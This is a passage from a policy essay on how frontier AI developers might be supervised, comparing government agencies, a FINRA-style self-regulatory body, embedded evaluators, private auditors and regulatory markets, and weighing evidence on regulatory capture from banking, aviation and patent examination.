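| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses them; nobody has settled who should pay | Roughly what an employee can see | Their own conclusions, with some redactions | Nothing |
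| Private auditors | The developer usually chooses and pays | Whatever the standard requires | An opinion or certificate | Nothing directly, though a developer may need the certificate |

### Examiners who work for the government

An agency would have the strongest legal position because, under Wills's proposal, it could revoke a developer's licence. It can also handle classified information, which tests of a model's ability to hack or design pathogens may well produce. Writing a regulation can take years, but an agency official with discretion can tell a company to stop a test the next day.

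Hiring would be harder. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out that the people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector. Nguyen and Tabassi know the problem firsthand, since both have held senior AI posts in the US government.

The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, is more worried about who would control the agency. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI agency for blocking a model, or for refusing to block one. CAISSI, the government's existing AI safety centre within the Commerce Department, may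 already be losing some of its independence from the president. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Congress could try to give an AI regulator the Federal Reserve's independence, but the courts might not allow it. In 2025 the Supreme Court described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body with its own historical tradition, and a new AI agency would have little claim to such a tradition. A state agency like New York's new office, which answers to the governor, would avoid this problem, but that office will start with far weaker powers than Wills wants.

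Another answer to Gadinis's objection is that an official who can hold back a product worth billions of dollars should probably be accountable to someone voters can remove. Bank supervisors have been partly independent of that control for a century, and people still disagree about whether they should have been.

### A FINRA for AI

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 US securities brokers and gets most of its money from their fees. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so a broker can't avoid the rules by leaving. FINRA drafts rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, invites comments and decides whether to approve them. FINRA's examiners then visit brokers, read their records and question their staff.

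Suppose the examiners find that a brokerage firm has been steering retired customers into risky bonds because it earns a high commission on them. FINRA can fine the firm, suspend the people responsible or expel the firm, which would end its business with the public. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a similar AI body on July 14, 2026. Developers would fund the body, and independent technical experts would sit on its board. Developers would submit each new model up to 30 days before release for tests of its cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States.

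The new body would resemble FINRA more in its funding and legal position than in its daily work. FINRA examines how brokers behave, whereas the new body would mainly test products before release, so it might never see a model that a developer kept for its own engineers. To supervise internal deployment, it would need something like FINRA's right to inspect a member's records.

The Trump administration was already considering its own plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The idea appealed to developers partly because government interventions, such as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, had been unpredictable. But officials had not decided which tests the regulator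 would run, who would fund it or how the SEC would oversee AI companies.

The plan has not got much further. The administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Gadinis described the Treasury's version as a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the parent agency may also have changed. The White House Accord, which Trump and the companies signed later that month, relies on the companies' own controls and outside assessors.

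An executive order would have been a weak foundation anyway. FINRA's authority over brokers comes from an act of Congress, and a president probably couldn't force developers to join a private body without one. Even with a statute, the body's power to stop a company would have limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court prevented FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. If courts treated an AI body the same way, it might need a government agency to confirm an order that threatened a developer's business. Confirmation could take a day or several months, depending on how Congress wrote the law.

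### Six members instead of three thousand

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body inspired by FINRA could be reasonable, but they consider choosing the institution the easy part. They worry most about money. Before 2008, the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. FINRA tries to protect itself by having more public governors than industry governors on its board, but the public governors may still develop conflicts of interest over time, which the Council on Foreign Relations authors call "composition drift".

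The proposal would therefore separate three jobs and their budgets. One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common AI benchmarks. Running the evaluations would be the third job. A developer that paid for a testing laboratory would have no financial influence over the pass mark.

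Frontier AI developers could have more influence over an industry-funded supervisor than brokers have over FINRA, because there are far fewer of them. If one of FINRA's 3,000 members stopped paying, its budget would barely change. An AI body might have six members, each supplying about 17 per cent of the budget if they shared the costs equally. Compulsory fees would stop a member from withdrawing its funding, but six companies could still agree on a common position much more easily than 3,000 brokers can.

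The proposed body would also have guaranteed access to models. Evaluators now usually need the developer's permission, sign a non-disclosure agreement and renegotiate access for each release. Guaranteed access would make the body a target for spies, though, and FINRA has never had to protect a finding that was a national security asset. An AI body would need some of the security of an intelligence agency while remaining separate from the intelligence agencies.

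Two of their other concerns are harder to solve through the body's design. Allies in Europe and Asia may not accept standards from an American body that AI companies fund, and the public may not trust a body that ignores jobs and privacy. The lack of an agreed measure of AI safety would also hamper this body as much as any other, which is a reason to give it inspectors as well as a testing laboratory.

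Graham Steele (2026) takes a stricter view in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, arguing from finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA fits this description because the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version would need an agency above it that understood frontier models well enough to do the same, so the government would still need to hire some experts.

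### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other frontier developers. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He wrote that the arrangement "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

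Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a case for working inside the company that doesn't depend on the comparison with banks. It explains that outsiders who test only the final version of a model miss risks from internal deployment and weak procedures inside the company. Apollo tests models for a living and has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument fits the Hugging Face breach, where a final test before release would have come far too late.

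On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio and in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

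Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic. They can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). How much this matters depends on whether "sensitive" covers only details whose removal would protect the public, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, or also facts whose removal would protect the company, such as the failure of a safeguard.

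Other developers have promised less. Under the accord, the other signatories agreed only to an outside auditor or evaluator, and several of them have given METR access only temporarily. At the end of November, Amodei was still calling for a law requiring embedded evaluators.

### What an evaluator can't order

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that the banking comparison leaves out the most important part. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of her remarks, bank supervisors can give a bank orders and even close it, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. If the company also chose the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks they would look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up on its own.

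Albert Ziegler, whose team at XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but he thinks they can force a company to make an informed decision. This is valuable when the main problem is that the company doesn't understand the risk, which was part of OpenAI's problem before the Hugging Face breach. Hill's objection matters most when the company understands the risk and wants to go ahead anyway.

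Evaluators can publish their findings, which gives them one advantage over bank supervisors, whose findings are confidential. The threat of publication could change a developer's behaviour without a legal order. But it works slowly, and badly against a company that expects customers not to care.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Joe Benton recently left Anthropic's research staff for METR to work on embedded evaluation. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits at Berkeley, credits METR with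 being very open about its contract with OpenAI. But she argues that an outside body, not the company being evaluated, should decide who is qualified to evaluate, what they may inspect and where their findings go.

Accenture raises a different concern because it was already Anthropic's business partner. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. SEC rules generally bar a listed company's auditor from having a direct business relationship with it. Under a similar rule, Accenture would probably have to choose between selling Anthropic's models and evaluating them. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how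 they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

### Amodei's outline for a law

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators part of a larger scheme of five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. As in Amodei's June proposal, outside tests would be compulsory and the government could block a dangerous release. It could also block internal training or deployment if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The remaining two principles would slow both the use of AI to improve AI and the industry as a whole, partly through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

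Hill objected that anyone who believes AI could destroy society must want an independent supervisor with the power to shut it down. The November outline largely meets this objection by giving the government that power. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

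But the evaluators' findings need to reach officials reliably. Under the outline, developers would share sensitive information about risks and incidents with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". If a law kept the word "or", a developer could tell only its evaluators about a serious incident, and the officials with the power to block the model might never hear of it. Congress could solve this by requiring evaluators to send serious findings to the government and the company at the same time.

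Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have called AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats.

### Auditors with something to audit against

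Gadinis would give the government a less direct role. He argues that developers already have elaborate internal processes but lack an independent check on them. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, but an outsider can't tell how well. He wants a board to write a standard for frontier laboratories, and trained auditors to verify that each laboratory meets it.

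His model is accounting, where professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. For its first 25 years, the committee was effectively a club, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but not over the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards, and a similar private board writes the American ones.

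This history shows that a private board can write rules with real force and stay somewhat independent of politicians. It gives less reason to trust auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, even though an independent board had set American accounting standards for almost 30 years. Congress responded the next year by creating another body to inspect auditors. The SEC appoints that body's members, so the president can influence it through the SEC. Gadinis's scheme would probably need a similar body, which would bring back some of the presidential control he hopes to avoid.

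Private boards can also be slow. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board began work on a new standard for recognising revenue in 2002 and issued it in 2014, whereas AI developers have replaced their best models several times in a single year.

AI auditors would also need unusual skills. According to 凤凰网科技, Christina Ho, a former member of the body that inspects US auditors, says traditional auditors often check whether a company followed the right process. An AI auditor would also have to check the system and its outputs, and Ho thinks very few people can do that. An auditor without those skills could certify that the right people had signed a release memo without noticing that the test behind it was worthless.

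### Letting the auditors compete

Under Dean Ball's voluntary scheme, several private regulators would certify developers, and certification would shield them from some lawsuits. A regulator could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules, and the government could revoke the licence of a regulator that ignored violations. Certified developers would therefore have some reason to follow the rules, although a developer that didn't care about lawsuits could decline to join.

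The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would make participation compulsory. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcome, and companies must buy oversight from one of several licensed private regulators, which compete to find the cheapest or most inventive way to achieve it. For driverless cars, a government could set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded it. The scheme lets the government draw on private expertise without understanding every method.

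Private regulation suits frontier AI less well because the worst outcomes are rare. A private regulator whose clients had caused no pandemic in five years might be excellent or merely lucky. The government would have to judge it by test results and internal controls, which would take many of the skills the government had hoped private regulators would supply.

Competition could also reward leniency. If a strict regulator takes six months to certify a model and a relaxed one takes six weeks, a developer has a reason to choose the relaxed one. Anthropic's June framework would require each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The framework also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment would weaken the market that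 Hadfield and Clark rely on, but this seems worthwhile when there are only a few developers and a single lenient review could lead to great damage.

OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework that depends on outside assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the assessors or their measurement methods. Most of the institutions the framework needs do not exist yet, and the institute expects policymakers to do much of the building.

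### Which combinations could work?

Only a government, or a private body it has empowered, can force an unwilling company to stop. Governments can delegate most of the other work, so lawmakers don't have to choose a single supervisor.

One promising option is an agency with legal powers and embedded evaluators who work on its behalf. UK bank supervisors already do something similar when they require a bank to pay for an outside expert's investigation. An AI agency could choose the evaluators, charge the developer for them and decide what the developer must show them. The evaluators could report a worrying event to the company and the agency on the same day, and the agency could order a pause in testing while it asked questions. This would answer Hill's objection about powers and Raji's about who chooses the evaluators.

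A standards board would fit well with Illinois's law, which will require yearly audits from 2028 but has auditors check developers mostly against the developers' own frameworks. If the board wrote a minimum standard and the state adopted it, an auditor could report that a framework was too weak. The state would still need the power to act on the report, since an audit with no consequences is what Raji calls "audit washing".

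A self-regulatory body like FINRA could employ the evaluators permanently and pay them more than the civil service does, so it might attract more expertise than a government agency could. It would charge compulsory fees, so it wouldn't have to negotiate with each developer. A government agency would approve its rules and hear appeals. However, the body would take the longest to set up and would be funded by six powerful members.

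Any of these arrangements would change how company staff talk to evaluators. An engineer may speak freely to METR's staff today because the worst they can do is publish an embarrassing report. She might be more careful if her remark could lead an official to halt a release. A legal right of access would secure the logs and test results, but it couldn't make her mention odd behaviour she had chosen not to record.

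## Could companies or politicians capture the supervisors?

Any of these supervisors would have wide discretion over a few very rich companies and would do much of its work in private. Regulatory capture is a regulator's tendency to serve those it regulates at the public's expense. In the debate about AI, people use the term for two problems. A large company may obtain rules that keep smaller rivals out, or supervisors may go easy on a company they know well. Opponents of supervision also fear that politicians could use a supervisor's discretion against a company they dislike.

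Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. If courts can easily overrule an agency, it is less useful to a vengeful president but also less able to stop a dangerous model.

### Rules that keep rivals out

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. The state can stop a rival from opening, which a company can't lawfully do itself. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

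Stigler's explanation was that such rules have few winners and many losers. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $3 a year each and earns five companies $60 million each. No household will spend an afternoon fighting it, but each company can afford lobbyists to defend it. The theory works less well for the many rules that industries oppose, such as limits on pollution.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has made this kind of accusation against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he objected that Anthropic wanted to require developers to get Washington's permission before releasing a model, though he allowed that its motive might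 be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September he was arguing that product liability should discipline developers instead of an approval regime. Most recently, at the end of November, he argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but start-ups can't.

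Sacks has interests of his own, since he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out, and such investors often gain when rules stay light. But people who want more regulation have made complaints similar to his. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

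Anthropic replies that it tries to spare small companies. Its co-founder Jack Clark argued in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. In August 2026 Amodei said the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Fortune, he pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or training spending, and to rules that cover only the most advanced models.

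California's SB 53 works this way, since most of its duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The law places little burden on a start-up with revenue of $20 million. Stigler's worry still applies to a company with $480 million, which would take on the duties just as it began to compete seriously with the leaders.

### A draft bill that angered both sides

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But the draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, and *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Kumar and Manning forecast that dozens of models will soon pass even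 a threshold ten times higher, which partly supports his warning.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

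The draft also made it hard for the government to block a model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but would not have let the department set a standard for a safe model.

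A law that covered many rivals while barely restraining the largest companies would fit Stigler's theory of regulation. But these two complaints partly weaken each other, because a cheap audit from a self-certified auditor is not much of a barrier to a start-up. The draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted protection from officials than from competitors. Hashim also reads it as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

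Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Six weeks later, in his November outline, Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases. The criticism may have changed the company's position, or Amodei may have wanted this all along.

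### Telling self-interest from sincere concern

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who sold alcohol when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' motives didn't affect whether the ban was a good idea. Likewise, whether a company is sincere or selfish doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes will protect the public or ruin its competitors.

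Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, sets a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture has to define the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the shift. Sacks and Karpf mostly show who would gain, which falls well short of that test. Congress has not passed Anthropic's proposals, so there is no policy yet to test.

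Some evidence bears on motive. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic, so he did not invent the concern to help the company. He may still have come to prefer remedies that suit it. It also matters whether a company makes sacrifices that its competitors don't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back its releases and delayed pretraining its next model for six weeks. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. An outsider would need to see the forecasts from before each decision to know how much it gave up.

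A legislator could learn more by offering Anthropic the audits it had asked for, but only for developers with more than $10 billion in revenue. A company that mainly wanted to burden start-ups would lose interest. This test can also mislead, since a sincere company might object that a small developer can build a dangerous model too. Private lobbying papers are probably the best evidence, because they show what a company asks for when it doesn't expect the public to read them. The leaked draft counted against Anthropic for that reason, although a draft can also reflect a guess about what Congress will accept.

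### How supervisors grow lenient

Companies can capture supervisors materially or culturally. In material capture, a supervisor goes easy on a company because she hopes for a job there or gains in some other way. In cultural capture, she comes to see the world as the company does. James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people in their own social circles. A culturally captured supervisor can sincerely believe she is serving the public, and it's hard for outsiders to tell whether the company captured her or had the better argument.

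Leniency can be measured in banking because state and federal examiners take turns rating the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this alternation, as Correia and colleagues later did, to compare the two sets of ratings. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then offset some of the downgrades by upgrading more often. More banks failed in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider.

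The economists found no sign that the hope of a bank job explained the gap. It was related to local economic conditions, which state examiners seemed to weigh differently, and to some extent to state examiners' smaller resources. A state examiner may not want to make a local bank cut lending during a recession. An AI supervisor could face similar pressure if a state's economy depended on a developer or its data centres.

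Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied banking regulators' careers in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), using a large sample of published CVs. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were being lenient to get jobs later. This fits the explanation that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules. That isn't entirely reassuring, because it gives regulators a reason to like complicated rules. The study also found that departures rose in booms and that better-educated staff stayed for shorter periods.

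A study of US patent examiners is more worrying. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They showed much of the same leniency toward other firms that might have hired them. Patent examiners may be a better comparison for AI supervisors than bank examiners are, because they judge the technical work of firms they could later join.

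Evidence of cultural capture comes mostly from insiders' accounts. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. His report described staff who deferred to banks, feared contradicting their superiors and weakened their findings to reach consensus. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Interviews like these can't show how much risk the deference allowed, but Beim had unusual access and no obvious reason to make the New York Fed look bad.

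Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and concluded that Goldman Sachs, the bank she was examining, had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Her managers disagreed, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. It cited her performance, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, including one in which a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady".

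In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how the OCC protects its supervision of large banks from capture. It found safeguards in place but judged that the OCC could improve them, including by documenting supervisory decisions better. Because the GAO was assessing safeguards, its review doesn't show that any bank had captured the OCC's examiners. Good records would help a reviewer detect capture, because they would show when a manager softened an examiner's finding and why.

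### Boeing's employees at work for the FAA

Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. They knew the aircraft better than the FAA's staff did, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

A House committee's 2020 report on the crashes cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, so delegation alone does not explain the agency's leniency.

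Information also failed to reach the FAA. Both crashes involved software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a faulty sensor. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. That group then left the software out of its report. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say over which company employees may act on its behalf and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

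Like the FAA, an AI regulator will be tempted to delegate checks to the companies it oversees, because the people who best understand a model work for its developer. Legislators could use that knowledge with less risk by having developers' staff explain their tests to officials, while people the developer doesn't pay decide whether the tests are good enough.

### What an evaluator could earn next door

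AI companies pay far more than governments do. Karpf says he keeps seeing advertisements from Anthropic for entry-level staff at around $400,000 a year, and that competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000, which is generous for a British civil servant.

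Karpf imagines an evaluator working in Anthropic's offices who has the same skills as the staff and analyses the same data for a fifth of the pay. He thinks she will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's funders matched her pay instead, she would depend on people with money in the company. He compares this to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. It is plausible that she would apply for a job, but Lucca and colleagues' findings suggest that an evaluator who wants to be hired might try to impress the company by asking hard questions. She would be less likely to do so if the company saw hard questions as disloyal.

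Wills thinks governments can recruit some talented people without matching salaries, by offering them a chance to serve the public and real authority over decisions. This should work for some people, though authority is worth less if politicians often overrule the supervisors. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded self-regulatory body that could pay market wages. Each member company would have a seat on the board, and the companies would lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. The paper concedes the risk of capture but argues that companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. Lending staff would bring in expertise, but it would also create the daily contact and shared identity that Kwak warns about.

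Finding the money for supervisors' salaries would be easier than persuading a legislature to pay each supervisor about twice the federal maximum. If 130 supervisors oversaw six developers and each earned $400,000, their salaries would total $52 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of the revenue of Anthropic alone, which was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Fortune. Even at $400,000, some engineers could earn twenty times as much by leaving.

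### A designation from the Pentagon

Higher pay and long careers for supervisors do not protect a company from a government that wants to punish it. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions.

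Two courts then reached different results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, The Next Web reported, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

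The rulings concern separate laws, so they don't flatly contradict each other. The government also has a serious argument, since an army has reason to worry about a supplier that can change a weapon's software and objects to how the army wants to use the weapon. But the government could have addressed that worry by buying from someone else. The designation went further and arose from a policy dispute, so it looks to critics like a punishment.

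The Pentagon was acting as a customer, which can refuse to buy a model. An AI supervisor with the powers Wills proposes could do more damage by keeping the model from everyone. If litigation took six months, a developer could win in court and find that nobody wanted the model any more. Blocking a model would also hurt foreign users. After the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the British government began assessing how losing such models would affect the country, according to Fortune.

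Supervisors can also apply pressure without a formal order. One example involves New York's Department of Financial Services, which will soon receive the state's reports on AI incidents. The National Rifle Association accused the department's head of using her power over insurers to make them cut ties with the association after a school shooting in 2018. It alleged that she told one insurer she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped dealing with gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An appeals court later ruled that she was immune from damages.

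These cases make Anthropic's wish for strict court review easier to understand, but its draft would have slowed officials even when a danger was obvious. A law could instead let officials stop a release immediately for, say, 21 days if they named the danger and put their evidence in writing. To extend the stop, they would need approval from a judge, who would weigh the harm of releasing the model against the harm of delay. This would limit open retaliation but do much less about private hints by phone, so supervisors would also need to log their contacts with companies and the White House.

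### What the remedies cost

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* collects remedies for capture, mostly from banking. They mainly address lenient supervision, and few have much direct evidence behind them.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Move supervisors to another company at least every five years | Common in banking, but its effect on leniency is unclear | The supervisor's knowledge of one company's systems loses much of its value |
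| Work away from the company's offices | The New York Fed tried it, with no clear measure of the effect | Supervisors overhear less and have fewer informal conversations |
| Bar supervisors from joining a company for several years | US law bars senior bank examiners for one year | Skilled people may refuse the job |
| Examine one issue at several companies | Reveals companies that get unusually gentle treatment | Staff must understand several companies and may know each less well |
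| Give several agencies overlapping duties | Agarwal and colleagues show that a second agency can be much stricter | Each agency needs its own experts |
| Have outsiders review the supervisors | Reviews have found serious faults, often after a crisis | Reviewers need similar skills and access to secrets |
| Hire people with different views, or appoint a devil's advocate | Laboratory experiments favour real dissenters | Some recruits may know less about frontier models |

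Supervisors need to rotate between companies more often in AI. ChatGPT was only four years old in November 2026, so a supervisor with a five-year limit could have been at OpenAI for the chatbot's whole history. A two-year limit might be more sensible, but a newcomer may be reluctant to contradict her predecessors, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

A long ban on joining industry would make it particularly hard to recruit supervisors. A three-year ban covering all of the frontier developers, of which there are about six, would close off many of the best jobs in the field, and much of a supervisor's technical knowledge would be out of date when it ended. A ban covering only the company she had examined would put off fewer recruits. But the patent examiners were also lenient towards firms that had not hired them, so the narrower ban would address only part of the problem. One compromise is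 a one-year ban on joining any frontier developer, with the government paying the supervisor's salary during that year.

Overlapping agencies are among the best-supported safeguards against capture, provided that companies can't choose between them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it oversaw. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A frontier developer that sells in California, New York and Europe can't escape one authority by choosing another. A federal law that overrode the states would remove some of this protection, leaving the federal government as the only American authority a company had to win over.

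Experimental evidence supports independent checks on private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than of an AI model's tendency to deceive.

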